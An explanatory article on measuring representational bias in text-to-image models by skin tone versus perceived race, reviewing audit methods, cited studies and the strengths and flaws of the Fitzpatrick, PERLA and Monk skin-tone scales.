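# Measuring representational bias in text-to-image models by skin tone instead of race

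## Generated people, skin tone and race

A text-to-image model generates a picture from a written description, called the prompt. When the prompt asks for a person, the model invents one, with a face, an apparent age and gender, and a skin colour that the prompt may not have mentioned. Researchers audit these models by generating many images from chosen prompts and measuring who appears in them. They are looking for representational bias, a systematic pattern in whom a model depicts, in what roles, and with how much variety. Researchers disagree about how to describe the people in the images. Some sort them into racial categories. Others measure skin tone, arguing that race is neither biological nor reliably visible, and that an invented person has no race.

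The models learn from captioned images, mostly from the web. Stable Diffusion, a family of freely downloadable models that much of this research examines, drew its training images from a collection of about five billion. It makes a picture by diffusion, which means it starts from random visual noise and removes the noise in many small steps, steering the picture towards the prompt. Each run starts from different noise, so the same prompt produces a different person each time.

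An observer therefore learns very little from one picture. Balestrio (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, ran four near-synonymous prompts 400 times each through two commercial models, OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 and Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image, and had software guess the gender of every face. "A person" produced men in about 64% of the GPT images and 1% of the Gemini images. When the prompt was "someone", the GPT share of men dropped to 27.5%. A single image could not have shown these differences, since a user who typed "a person" into GPT Image once had a better than one-in-three chance of getting a woman. An audit describes a distribution, the share of runs in which each kind of person appears.

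### Three forms of representational bias

The simplest form of representational bias is in who appears when the prompt names no gender, race or skin tone. AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024), in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, used Stable Diffusion XL to generate 10,000 images from the prompt "a photo of a person". They then used a classifier of perceived race, meaning the race viewers ascribe to a face, which labelled 47% of the people White, 33% Black, 5% Indian and 3% Asian.

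A model can also associate kinds of people with roles or traits. When AlDahoul and colleagues asked for images of a terrorist, the most common label was Middle Eastern, and none of the images showed a White person. Such associations can persist even when the prompt contradicts them. In *Demographic Stereotypes in Text-to-Image Generation*, Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2023) tried to break the link between poverty and dark skin by asking Stable Diffusion for "a white poor person". The people in the images still had darker skin, but now with blue eyes and other features that viewers traditionally associate with whiteness.

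A model could give every group an equal share of images and still draw the members of each group alike, and counting the groups would not reveal this. In the images that AlDahoul and colleagues examined, nearly all Middle Eastern men had beards, brown skin and traditional dress. AlDahoul and colleagues built two separate modifications of the model, one to even out the shares of race and gender and another to vary the faces within a race.

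Researchers have studied sameness less than the other forms. Wan, Subramonian and colleagues (2024), in *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation*, reviewed 36 papers and sorted those on skin-tone bias under three headings: default generation, occupations, and characteristics and interests. None of these headings covers how alike the members of a group look.

One reason to study generated pictures of people is representational harm, which Wilson, Ghosh and Caliskan (2025), in *Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion's Representation of Stigma Through Skin Tones*, say occurs when depictions erase a group or show it in an unfavourable or demeaning light. There is some experimental evidence that the pictures affect viewers. In a preregistered survey experiment by AlDahoul and colleagues, people showed less racial and gender bias after seeing an inclusive set of generated faces and more after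 seeing a non-inclusive set. Labelling the images as AI-generated made no detectable difference.

### Race, ethnicity, skin tone and colorism

Race is a social classification. Societies sort people into groups such as Black, White and Asian by ancestry and appearance, and they set the boundaries differently at different times. Ethnicity refers to a shared origin, culture, language or religion. Audits tend to mix the two. AlDahoul and colleagues count "Latinx or Hispanic" among their six races, while Wilson and colleagues list Black and Native American as ethnic identities and note that many of the listed terms could equally indicate race.

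Skin tone is narrower than race. It describes how light or dark skin appears and, in more complete measures, how red or yellow. An observer can see it in a picture and, with some care over the lighting, measure it. Colorism is discrimination by skin tone, and it happens within racial groups as well as between them. For example, an employer might prefer the lighter-skinned of two equally qualified Black applicants. Hue may matter as well as lightness. Wilson and colleagues cite earlier research in which people with yellower skin were more likely to experience discrimination.

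Race and skin tone are related, but nobody can reliably infer one from the other. In *Gender Shades*, a test of face-analysis software, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) observed that people who identify as Black in the US have skin of many hues. The lighter of those hues are also common among people who identify as Latino or Middle Eastern, and some South Asians have darker skin than many Black Americans. Buolamwini and Gebru concluded that a test set whose Black faces are all light-skinned does not adequately represent darker-skinned people, whatever its racial make-up.

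Auditing a generator by race alone or skin tone alone can also miss an absence that the other method would catch. Suppose a model generates a hundred people, none with dark skin, and viewers would call thirty of them Black. An audit by race label would find Black people well represented but miss the lack of dark skin. If thirty of the hundred instead had dark skin, but viewers would call all thirty South Asian and nobody in the set Black, a skin-tone audit would find plenty of dark skin but miss the lack of Black people.

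### The steps of an audit

In most audits, researchers choose prompts, generate images, describe the person in each image, tally the descriptions into a distribution, and compare that distribution with a baseline.

The choice of prompts depends on the form of bias being measured. Neutral prompts such as "a person" test what a model generates by default, while prompts with occupations or adjectives test its associations. Even "a person" and "someone" produced different results, so Balestrio recommends against relying on a single neutral prompt.

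Audits differ in how many images they generate per prompt. Cho, Zala and Bansal (2022) generated nine in *DALL-Eval*, Bianchi and colleagues 100, Balestrio 400, and AlDahoul and colleagues 10,000. Generating more images reduces sampling error. If a model depicts some group in half of all runs, the observed share will, 19 times in 20, fall within about 33 percentage points of the truth with nine images, 10 points with 100, 5 points with 400 and 1 point with 10,000. Nine images can still be useful when researchers pool them over many prompts, as Cho and colleagues did, but researchers can learn little from them about any one occupation.

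In the last step, researchers compare the model's output with a reference distribution of races or skin tones. The choice of reference can change whether a group counts as overrepresented or underrepresented. AlDahoul and colleagues found that 47% of the generated people were White, nearly three times an equal share among six races. But in a sample of 88,714 images from the model's training collection, White people made up 63%, so by that standard the model generated too few. Bianchi and colleagues compared generated workers with US labour statistics and found that Stable Diffusion's software developers were White and male more often than the real ones.

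The dispute over race and skin tone concerns the third step, the description of each person. Balestrio's audit shows how the choice can change the result, because it describes the same images both ways. The classifier labelled 96.9% of the GPT people and 95.9% of the Gemini people White, but the two models differed widely in skin tone. For the prompt "a person", 94% of the GPT images fell into the two lightest of the six Fitzpatrick skin types, a dermatological scale, compared with 28% of the Gemini images. Make-up may explain some of that gap. Gemini's people were nearly all women, and Balestrio noticed that the models often gave women blush and warm-toned cosmetics, which shift the measured colour.

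The two descriptions also disagree about individual images. The race classifier labelled 38 of the 1,600 GPT people Black, but only about four GPT images measured as type IV or darker, so more than thirty of those 38 people had skin that the colour measurement placed in the lighter half of the scale. About 33 Gemini images measured as one of the two darkest types, yet the classifier labelled nobody in the Gemini images Black. These may really have been light-skinned Black people and dark-skinned people of other groups, or one of the two instruments may have been wrong. Balestrio's published totals are compatible with either explanation.

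### From face analysis to image generators

The best-known precedent for recording skin tone instead of race in these audits is *Gender Shades*, which tested commercial software that classifies faces in photographs as male or female. Buolamwini and Gebru assembled photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and a dermatologist determined each person's Fitzpatrick skin type. They classed types I to III as lighter and types IV to VI as darker. The products, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, were right about 88% to 94% of the time overall, but their error rates were 20.8% to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

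Since most of the darker faces came from African parliaments and most of the lighter ones from Nordic parliaments, differences in the quality of the official photographs might have explained the result. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this by looking only at the South African members, who had a wide range of skin types and consistent photographs, and found the same pattern. They cautioned that skin type itself might not be the cause, since darker skin might be correlated with facial geometries, or ways of presenting gender, that were rare in the software's training data.

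In "Gender Shades", Buolamwini and Gebru gave two reasons for not labelling images by race. Features vary widely within a racial or ethnic category, and the categories differ between countries and change over time within a country. They considered skin type a more visually precise label. It was also directly relevant to their subject, because default camera settings favour lighter skin, and a badly exposed face is harder for software to analyse. They thought race labels were suitable for some other kinds of data, such as the records used to predict who will reoffend.

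Only some of this applies to generated people. An image generator doesn't use a camera, so the point about cameras applies at most indirectly, through the photographs in its training data. *Gender Shades* also had correct answers to score against, and it used skin type only to group the test faces. In an audit of a generator, skin tone is the result being measured, and there is no correct answer for what "a person" should look like. The two objections to race labels still apply, with the added difficulty that a generated person can't be asked how they identify.

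Audits of image generators began to measure skin tone instead of race in 2022. In *How well can Text-to-Image Generative Models understand Ethical Natural Language Interventions?*, Bansal, Yin and colleagues (2022) analysed skin colour and declined to infer race from anyone's appearance. Three raters judged whether the person in each image was light-skinned or dark-skinned, or answered that they could not tell. These judgements recorded "observed" skin colour, the colour that other people see, so the method still depended on human judgement. Bansal and colleagues contrasted their choice with the first version of *DALL-Eval*, in which Cho and colleagues had analysed race. Cho and colleagues later replaced that analysis with one of skin tone.

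The vocabulary has been slower to change. Wan and colleagues use the heading "skintone bias" in their survey both for studies that measured skin tone and for studies that ran race classifiers, so readers have to check what the researchers recorded.

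## Why race labels fit generated people badly

Researchers who avoid race labels give four reasons, often together. First, race is a social and political classification, so nobody can measure it from a body as they can height. Second, viewers do not judge race consistently, and a person's clothes can change their judgment. Third, a generated person has no ancestry or identity that a label could match. Fourth, software that sorts faces into fixed categories applies those categories in places where people do not use them. It helps to test these reasons separately, because the usual reply, that a label can simply record what viewers see, answers some much better than others.

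### A social and political classification

In *DALL-Eval*, Cho and colleagues replaced race with skin tone. They wrote that race is not a biological concept, and that a person's race may change and a person may have more than one. An observer who picks one category from a face may therefore get that person's racial identity wrong.

Politics has often set racial categories in the US. Benthall and Haynes (2019), in *Racial categories in machine learning*, recount that the law once limited naturalisation to "free white persons". In 1922 a Japanese applicant lost his case because he was not Caucasian, and a year later an applicant from Punjab lost his because he was not white, although he was Caucasian. The census had a "mulatto" category in 1870, added "quadroon" in 1890, dropped both in 1900, restored "mulatto" in 1910 and dropped it for good in 1930. Someone who lived through these changes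 could have changed category several times without any change in appearance.

Officials also changed how they collected the information. Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, point out that census interviewers used to decide a person's race, but from 1960 people classified themselves. This is a problem for audits that use official statistics as their reference distribution, because they compare how people describe themselves with how somebody else describes pictures.

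Benthall and Haynes conclude that a race label records a classification someone made at a particular time and place, not a "ground truth" about a person. They recommend that every label in a dataset come with a note of who made it, when, and in what circumstances. Few creators of face datasets provide one. In *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity* (2020), Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues examined the documentation of 92 image databases used in facial analysis. Fifteen of them labelled each image by race, ethnicity or skin colour, and only six of the fifteen explained where the categories came from or how they were applied. One of the six, the set of parliamentarians from *Gender Shades*, records skin type. The creators of another, MORPH, found 33 people whose records gave inconsistent races. They settled some cases by majority and others by looking at the photographs, and labelled the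 people they could not agree on "Other".

These problems are a good reason not to treat a race label as a fact about a face, but a weaker reason to stop recording race at all. Race is still a real social classification that people act on, and Hanna and colleagues warn against discarding it for that reason. Measuring skin tone can also lead to the same mistake if an auditor records dark skin as "Black". Hanna and colleagues welcome the move towards phenotype, meaning visible physical traits, but they tell researchers not to equate it with race.

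### How consistently viewers see race

People may assign a different race to the same face depending on the clothes shown with it, which may make race labels less consistent in an audit. *Looking the Part* (Freeman, Penner and colleagues, 2011) tested this with series of computer-morphed faces that ran from White to Black in 13 steps, each shown with either business clothes or a janitor's uniform. Participants had to classify each face as White or Black as quickly and accurately as they could. They chose "Black" more often when the same face appeared above a janitor's uniform, and "White" more often when it appeared above a suit.

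The effect was small. In the first experiment, the uniform raised the estimated odds of a "Black" answer by about a fifth, or roughly four percentage points for the most ambiguous faces. It made little difference for faces near either end of the series. In a second experiment, however, Freeman and colleagues tracked the path of the mouse that participants moved to answer. When participants called a face in a janitor's uniform White, the mouse tended to swerve towards "Black" on the way.

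When an audit asks a model for people in different jobs, the model usually draws clothes to match. If human raters then label the images by race, the clothes could influence their labels and account for a little of the difference between the generated janitors and executives. Cropping the images to the face would remove most of that problem, but it would also remove something that ordinary viewers see.

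Software is inconsistent in a different way, because classifiers trained on different datasets can label the same face differently. In *One Label, One Billion Faces*, Khan and Fu (2021) studied four face datasets that researchers use to test computer vision for fairness, all with nominally the same categories (Black, White, East Asian and South Asian). They trained one classifier on each dataset, so that each learned how that dataset's annotators assigned labels, and then ran all four on the same faces. On faces from its own dataset that were held back from training, a classifier matched the annotators' labels 81% to 93% of the time. On the other datasets, average agreement with the annotators' labels fell to between 72% and 81%.

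A classifier might do worse on a new dataset only because its training data lacked similar faces. To check this, Khan and Fu split each dataset into thirds and trained a classifier on each third. For three of the four datasets, these classifiers generally agreed with one another more than the classifiers trained on different datasets did, even though they had much less training data. The gap was modest, but it suggests that annotators of different datasets used somewhat different rules for the same labels.

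Khan and Fu measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when all raters agree and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. Average agreement was highest for faces labelled Black, at 0.78, and lowest for faces labelled White, at 0.615. They suspected the datasets contained only a narrow range of Black faces, so they collected photographs of people from eight ethnic groups, two for each racial category.

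| Region | Group with higher agreement | Group with lower agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Gambian, 0.89 | Ethiopian, 0.58 |
| Europe | Icelandic, 0.94 | Sardinian, 0.49 |
| East and South East Asia | Korean, 0.96 | Filipino, 0.47 |
| South Asia | Bengali, 0.70 | Balochi, 0.35 |

The classifiers agreed almost completely about Koreans and Icelanders but often disagreed about Filipinos and Sardinians. Each group had only 27 to 49 faces, so the exact figures are uncertain, but some of the gaps between groups are very wide. Khan and Fu take these differences as evidence that the categories partly encode stereotypes, and that people who do not fit the stereotypes do not clearly belong to any one category.

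The same experiments also show that the labels are far from arbitrary. Even the worst result on an unfamiliar dataset matched the annotators' labels 64% of the time, while guessing among four equally common categories would match 25% of the time. Khan and Fu infer that all four datasets share a core set of rules. Most of the instability is therefore at the edges of the categories.

Generated faces may lie further from the boundaries between race categories than photographed faces do. Stereotyped people, such as the bearded Middle Eastern men that AlDahoul and colleagues found, should be easy for a classifier to label. If so, race labels would become less reliable as an image model improved and drew a wider range of people.

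### No fact for the label to match

Many researchers now prefer self-identification to labels assigned by others, but a generated person cannot self-identify or correct a wrong label. Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues (2023) start their audit, *Stable Bias*, from this problem. They argue that "fictive humans" have no inherent gender or ethnicity and do not belong to socially constructed groups.

How much this removes becomes clearer from a list that Hanna and colleagues adapt from earlier sociological work. It separates several things that people mean by "race":

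- the identity a person feels
- the box they tick on a form
- the race they believe others see in them
- the race others do see, whether at first glance or after hearing the person's accent and surname
- phenotype, such as skin colour and hair texture

A generated person has no racial identity, cannot report a race on a form, and has no beliefs about how others see their race. A still image also carries no accent. The only aspects of race left are the viewer's first impression and the person's phenotype.

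A generated person has no actual race, so a race classifier's labels cannot be accurate in the ordinary sense. They can only be compared with labels from human viewers or other classifiers. The prompt doesn't establish the person's race either. If a user asks for "a Black doctor", an auditor can check whether viewers see a Black doctor, but that tests how well the model follows instructions. If the prompt doesn't mention race, the auditor has no requested race to check the image against.

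Race labels for ordinary photographs have a similar problem. Khan and Fu note that in most face datasets, annotators assigned the labels by looking at the pictures, without input from the people in them. "Accuracy" on such a dataset therefore means agreement with the annotators. With generated images, there is no real person who could be asked. Using skin tone avoids only part of the problem, because anyone can measure the colours in an image but there is no actual skin to compare them with.

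### How fixed categories spread

The last of the four arguments is about how racial categories spread through datasets and classifiers. Khan and Fu observe that someone who counts as Black in the United States may not in Brazil. Datasets include the categories without this context. Other researchers build on the datasets, software companies use the resulting classifiers, and a scheme that made some sense in one country becomes a standard elsewhere. Khan and Fu call this a "cultural export" because wealthy countries produce most of the datasets.

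Software can also make a contestable judgement look objective. *Facing Identity* (2024) argues that face analysis lends false legitimacy to a particular view of identity. It gives the example of Giggle, an online platform for women that used face recognition to decide whether would-be users were women before admitting them.

The danger for image generators is greatest when developers use a classifier to correct a model as well as to audit it. Suppose they adjust a model until the classifier counts equal numbers of Black, White, East Asian and South Asian people. The model could meet that target by drawing only people who look Gambian, Icelandic, Korean or Bengali, and never anyone who looks Ethiopian, Sardinian, Filipino or Balochi. Khan and Fu describe a similar case, in which software that sharpens blurred photographs sometimes turned people from minorities into White people. They warn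 that training on a racially balanced dataset might not fix this, because the software could still replace an Ethiopian's face with another from the "correct" category.

This argument rests more on plausible mechanisms than on measurement. Khan and Fu show that datasets differ in how they apply the categories, but did not trace any category from a dataset into public use. The harm also depends on how people use the labels. A researcher who publishes one table of results spreads the categories far less than a company that builds them into a product.

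Leaving race out also has a drawback. Benthall and Haynes describe a dilemma for designers of such systems. Using racial categories helps to entrench them, but if designers ignore the categories, the systems will go on reproducing racial inequality and nobody will be able to measure it.

### Recording perceived race

Someone who wants to keep race labels can accept most of this and reply that the labels are meant to describe what viewers perceive, not the generated person. Viewers see a Black nurse or an Asian engineer whether or not the person pictured has any ancestry, and stereotypes work through what viewers see. A label can record that perception without making any claim about biology or identity.

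There is good evidence that viewers see race in generated people. *The Role of Stereotypes in Jurors' Indian Status Determinations and Guilt Decisions* reviews research in which people sorted faces by race almost automatically, even when not asked to, and people with more stereotypical features faced more prejudice. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) surveys user studies in which participants recognised racial stereotypes in generated images and described them as disparaging or otherwise harmful. Benthall and Haynes expect users to ascribe race to the people a system depicts, based on visual cues, dress and context.

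Hanna and colleagues argue that because race has several dimensions, researchers should choose the one that fits their question. For instance, self-identified race suits a study of voting, while the race that others perceive suits a study of discrimination. Perceived race also suits a study of representational bias in images, because this bias concerns how depictions affect viewers and the groups the images appear to show.

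Labeling perceived race answers the objection that an invented person has no race, because perceived race depends on how viewers see the picture, which researchers can check by asking more of them. It also largely answers the objection that race is not biological, provided that auditors make claims only about perception. "Most raters saw a White man" is defensible, but "the model generated a White man" is a looser wording that readers may mistake for a claim about the invented person's actual race.

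Inconsistency is harder to dismiss, although some of it is not error when an audit measures perceived race. If a janitor's uniform makes viewers more likely to see a Black man, the audit ought to include that effect. But Khan and Fu cite research showing that people's own racial identity affects how they classify others, so the answer may depend on who the raters are. A sound record of perceived race would therefore use several raters, say who they were, and report how their answers were split. A single label from one classifier includes none of this information. It reproduces the habits of the people who labelled the training data, who may have little in common with the people who will see the images.

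The concern about spreading fixed categories still applies almost entirely, because raters must choose from a list and anyone who trains software on their answers passes that list on. Calling the result "perceived race" makes the claim more accurate, but it does not make the list suitable for another country. On balance, the reply justifies careful human judgements of perceived race, but gives much weaker support to automated labels, which are cheaper to collect. Some current audits record both race and skin tone. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026), for example, classifies generated people by both.

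### An audit without labels

Luccioni and colleagues took a different approach in *Stable Bias*. They accepted that viewers interpret some features of generated people as signs of gender or ethnicity, but thought that nobody could define those features in advance. So they generated reference images from prompts containing words for gender and ethnicity, then compared pictures of various professions with these images to see which ones they resembled.

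Luccioni and colleagues wrote reference prompts in the pattern "Photo portrait of a [ethnicity] [gender] at work". They used 17 options for ethnicity, including leaving it out, and four for gender: "man", "woman", "non-binary person" and "person". They ran each of the 68 resulting prompts ten times through each of Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2 and OpenAI's DALL-E 2, which gave 2,040 images.

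Next they converted each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar images have similar lists. They took the embeddings from a model that answers questions about pictures, while it was processing the question "What word best describes this person's appearance?" This helped focus the comparison on the person rather than the background. A clustering program then sorted the 2,040 embeddings into 24 groups. It started with each image in its own group and repeatedly merged the most similar groups, without information about which prompt produced each image.

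Finally, Luccioni and colleagues generated portraits for 146 professions from a US government list, without mentioning gender or ethnicity, and assigned each portrait to one of the 24 clusters. One cluster contained 40.1% of the portraits. Its reference images came mostly from prompts with "man" or no gender word. The most common ethnicity words in those prompts were "Caucasian" and "White"; prompts with no ethnicity word and prompts with "Latinx" came next. Luccioni and colleagues summarise the cluster as images from prompts describing White men. Four large clusters in which "woman" was prominent together contained 25.5% of the portraits.

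The method does not make the 24 clusters equal in size or breadth, so an equal split of about 4% each is a poor baseline. A cluster could take many portraits partly because it covered a wide range of appearances. Comparisons between systems avoid this problem because all three use the same clusters. For "laboratory technician", the dominant cluster was about twice as common in DALL-E 2's images as in Stable Diffusion's. Another cluster, whose reference images came largely from prompts for Black women, contained no DALL-E 2 technicians.

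### Whether racial words bring the categories back

Luccioni and colleagues began with ethnicities from the US census and added synonyms, so their reference images vary largely by census category. They acknowledge that this grounds the audit in North America. A group missing from the list can still appear in the profession images, but the method has no cluster designed to reveal it.

Luccioni and colleagues again use racial categories, more plainly this time, when they compare the systems with the US workforce. They add up the share of portraits in every cluster where "Black" is among the four most common ethnicity words. In the fifth of professions with the most Black workers, 22.1% of real workers describe themselves as Black, while these clusters contained 16.8% of the portraits from Stable Diffusion 1.4, 16.1% from Stable Diffusion 2, and 4.5% from DALL-E 2.

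The clusters are too mixed for those figures to be read as shares of Black people. In one cluster, the most common ethnicity words were "Southeast Asian", "Black", "Indigenous" and "Multiracial", and every portrait in it counts towards the "Black" total. A portrait that most viewers would see as Black is left out if it falls in another cluster. The totals could therefore be too high or too low. DALL-E 2's figure is far enough below the others that it probably reflects a real difference between the systems, but the gap between 16.8% and 22.1% is little evidence of one.

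Using a model's own pictures as the reference is also circular. The images for "Black woman" show what these three systems produce for those words, stereotypes included. Luccioni and colleagues noticed many stereotypical headdresses in the pictures of Native Americans. If a system drew a Native American accountant in ordinary office clothes, that portrait might resemble the reference images for some other group, and the audit would then miss a person who departed from the stereotype.

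Hanna and colleagues had raised a related objection three years earlier, against a proposal by Benthall and Haynes. To escape their dilemma, Benthall and Haynes had suggested that an algorithm could use information about appearance, class and ancestry, instead of racial categories, to look for groups that society has segregated. Hanna and colleagues replied that people would interpret such "race-like" groups as race anyway. They gave the example of genetic ancestry tests, whose customers treat the results as race despite warnings from geneticists. *Stable Bias* fits this prediction rather well, since its workforce comparison sets clusters that supposedly have no race beside figures for Black workers.

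The method still has advantages over a race classifier. Nobody has to label a generated person Black or White, and the mixed clusters show where groups overlap. The method also varies gender and ethnicity together, so the audit can find that a system seldom draws people who resemble its own images of Black women, even if it draws plenty of women and some Black men. But the results measure only resemblance to what the systems draw when a prompt contains certain words. They do not measure perceived race, because Luccioni and colleagues did not ask a panel of viewers whether the clusters matched what they saw.

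Racial words in a prompt are a problem only when they are used to describe the output. A researcher knows which words went into a prompt, but any race assigned to the resulting picture is an inference. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) describes a system that adds race and ethnicity labels to prompts to vary the people a model draws, then measures the results by skin tone to avoid "reading" race from images. This approach supports a more limited conclusion. It can show that a change in the prompts shifted the range of skin tones, but meeting a target for race does not guarantee any particular mix of skin tones, and the paper does not claim that the people in the images have the "correct" racial composition.

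## The skin-tone scales

Human skin varies continuously from light to dark, so counting people by skin tone requires dividing that range into steps. A skin-tone scale defines these steps with written descriptions or colour swatches, and an observer or a program picks the closest match. Auditors of image generators mostly use scales that dermatologists and social scientists made for living people. Some weaknesses of these scales come from their original purposes, and others appear only when a program applies the scales to pictures.

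### Fitzpatrick skin types

Thomas Fitzpatrick, a dermatologist at Harvard Medical School, devised his scale in 1975 to help doctors choose doses for a psoriasis treatment that combined a drug with ultraviolet light. According to an account reproduced in *Skin Tone and Medical Devices*, by the sociologist Ellis Monk, doctors had been judging patients' tolerance by their hair and eye colour, which led to dosing errors. Fitzpatrick instead asked how a patient's skin reacted to the sun. His scale runs from type I, skin that always burns and never tans, to type VI, skin that never burns.

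Fitzpatrick made his scale because appearance was a poor guide to how skin reacts to light. Auditors nevertheless infer the skin type from appearance. They can't classify a generated person by how their skin reacts to light, because there is no real skin to react.

The Fitzpatrick types are defined in words. Khan, Nguyen and colleagues point out in *How Well Do Contemporary and Historical Skin Color Rating Scales* that there is no standard set of reference images and that the colours in published charts of the scale differ widely. The choice of chart can therefore affect any audit that assigns types by colour. Balestrio matched each generated face to the nearest of six Fitzpatrick swatches, and another chart might have produced different shares of each type from the same images.

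The scale also makes few distinctions among dark skins. According to Dermatology Times, it did not cover non-white skin until a revision in 1976. Types V and VI were added later to include people of Asian, Indian and African heritage, and *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (2023) notes that the scale still represents light skin better than dark. Monk cites research that found the scale excluded most Black people and overstated how many had type IV skin. He adds that the usual swatches cover such a narrow middle range that they can be too dark for many light-skinned people and too light for many dark-skinned people.

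People may still talk about race after switching to Fitzpatrick types. *Beyond Skin Tone* (2023) cites a finding that up to half of dermatologists use the types to describe race or ethnicity.

### Palettes for survey interviewers

In 2003 Massey and Martin made a chart that interviewers for the New Immigrant Survey in the United States used to rate people's skin colour. It shows ten hands numbered from 1, the lightest, to 10, the darkest, and a rating of 0 stands for albinism. A graphic designer helped to make the chart, but the survey's documentation does not fully explain how its makers chose the colours. Other large American surveys, including the General Social Survey, later adopted it.

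The Project on Ethnicity and Race in Latin America (PERLA) made a palette of eleven swatches so that researchers would not have to rely only on self-reported race. The colours came from photographs on the internet. According to PERLA's *The Color Palette*, the researchers extensively tested whether interviewers found the palette easy to use and whether it covered the skin colours they met in the field. Interviewers rated the skin colour of each person's face without showing that person the palette.

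PERLA numbers its swatches from 1 for the lightest to 11 for the darkest, but Balestrio numbers them in reverse, so higher numbers mean lighter skin. He reports a mean of 8.90 for GPT Image 1.5's pictures of "a person", which would be 3.1 in PERLA's numbering if he simply reversed the order. Readers need to check the direction of the scale before comparing his figures with those of another study.

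Khan and colleagues measured the lightness of the swatches on both palettes using L*, a scale from 0 for black to 100 for white. On the New Immigrant Survey chart, the first and second hands differ by 16 units, but the eighth and ninth are equally light. Only one hand is lighter than about 70, so the chart may not distinguish well among White people. On the PERLA palette, the fifth and sixth swatches differ by 15 units, the two darkest have the same lightness, and the third is slightly lighter than the second, so a higher number does not always mean a darker swatch.

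### The Monk scale

Ellis Monk, who studies colorism at Harvard, began work on his scale in 2019. His wife was pregnant, the couple wondered what skin tone their child would have, and she suggested that he develop a comprehensive scale, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Teaching algorithms about skin tones* (2022). He settled on ten tones because he wanted to cover a wider range of skin than Fitzpatrick had, with few enough choices that people could use them reliably.

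Monk says that he drew on extensive fieldwork in the United States and Brazil, on software that creates faces for psychology experiments, and on world maps of ultraviolet exposure and skin tone. It is less clear how he got from these sources to the ten colours. Cook, Howard and colleagues (2024) write in *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias* that the method is not publicly known.

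The scale comes in two forms. One shows ten circles, each with several shades of a tone, and is meant for people who label images. The other shows ten flat swatches with colour codes, for researchers who need exact values. Programs that match images to the scale by colour generally use the flat swatches, and so ignore the variation within each tone. Under Monk's instructions, which are for living skin, the user prints the scale, punches a hole in each colour, holds the card against the skin and notes the closest match.

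Google had largely relied on Fitzpatrick types for its photo software. Developers who test a product on a scale that leaves out most dark skin cannot tell how well the product works for the people left out. Google's researchers were already in contact with Monk and looking for a replacement when they learned that he had made one. Axios' *Google adopts more inclusive skin tone model* (2022) reported that Google licensed the scale from him and released it for anyone to use. Google said it was using the scale to test face-detection software, evaluate photo filters, and let people narrow make-up image searches by skin tone.

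Monk and Google's researchers also tested whether people felt the scale included them. In *Which Skin Tone Measures are the Most Inclusive?* (2024), a team led by Courtney Heldreth of Google that included Monk and Eyee asked 2,214 people in the United States about three scales: Fitzpatrick's six types, Monk's ten tones, and the 40 shades of Fenty Beauty, Rihanna's cosmetics brand. Respondents, especially women, people of colour and people with darker skin, found the Fitzpatrick scale less inclusive than the other two. There was no statistically significant difference between Monk's ten tones and Fenty's 40.

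The survey is good evidence that Americans feel better represented by Monk's scale than by Fitzpatrick's. It also supports Monk's decision to limit the scale to ten tones, since Google's *A closer look at the research* says that raters could hardly use a 40-point scale reliably. But the survey did not test how closely the colours match people's skin, and people can feel included by a palette that does not match theirs very closely. Its authors also included Monk and employees of Google, which had adopted the scale.

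### Uneven steps and the nearest swatch

In *INFELM*, a test of nine image generators, Jin, Liu and colleagues at TikTok (2025) criticise the spacing of Monk's colours. Many audits find the skin in an image, average its colour and assign the image to the nearest Monk swatch. Jin and colleagues argue that this method assigns too many images to swatches 5 and 6, because together those two cover most of the colour space.

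Monk's published colour codes let us calculate the distance between neighbouring swatches. Each code gives the amounts of red, green and blue in a colour, from 0 to 255. Swatch 5 is (215, 189, 150) and swatch 6 is (159, 125, 84), so they differ by 56, 64 and 66, and the straight-line distance between them is √(56² + 64² + 66²), or about 108. From the lightest pair to the darkest, the distances between neighbouring swatches are 12, 11, 30, 50, 108, 47, 46, 43 and 23.

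A program switches from one swatch to the next at the halfway point between them. If the skin in a picture exactly matches swatch 5, its color has to move 54 units towards swatch 6 before the label changes. If it matches swatch 1, a move of just over 6 units towards swatch 2 is enough. Slightly dimmer light could therefore change a very pale person's label but not a medium-toned person's.

Suppose a model generated people whose colours were spread evenly along the path from swatch 1 to swatch 10. If the steps were equal, about a fifth of these people would fall into steps 5 and 6. With Monk's actual swatches, 42% would, and only 10% would fall into the three lightest steps combined. Jin and colleagues are right about the direction of the error, but "most" of the colour space is an overstatement. Real skin colours are not spread evenly along this path, so the size of the error depends on whom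 the model draws. A model that drew people with many different medium skin tones could appear to draw only two tones, while one that drew only very pale people could appear to draw three.

Differences in red, green and blue values correspond only loosely to the differences people see, so some audits, including Balestrio's, match colours in CIELAB, a colour space designed to fit human vision better. Swatches 5 and 6 are still 23 units apart in L*, the CIELAB measure of lightness, while the first four swatches together span only 7. Swatch 3 is also slightly lighter than swatch 2.

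It is harder to say how much of the error in real audits comes from the spacing. Jin and colleagues tested a nearest-swatch method on 2,337 generated faces that people had labelled with Monk tones, counting answers within one step as correct. Its precision was 36%, compared with 90% for a classifier they had trained. But the classifier was also designed to cope with uneven lighting, and it had learned from more than 9,000 other images in the same collection. The nearest-swatch method also averages the skin pixels, which Jin and colleagues consider another source of error. The experiment does not separate the effects of these differences from the effect of the spacing.

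Jin and colleagues trained part of their classifier on facial features, using pictures generated with prompts such as "a native American", which is awkward for anyone who measures skin tone to avoid race. The prompts covered six groups based largely on US census categories. Jin and colleagues say they used the categories only to make the training images diverse, but the classifier combines facial features with skin colour, so two faces of the same colour could receive different skin tones because their features differ.

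When Google released the scale, it said that equally spaced red, green and blue values would be the simplest choice but would ignore how colorism has affected different communities. That is a reasonable defence of uneven spacing when a person compares skin with the palette by eye to find a tone that looks right, but it does not help when a program treats the ten swatches as points in colour space and calculates which is nearest.

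### A scale built from measurements

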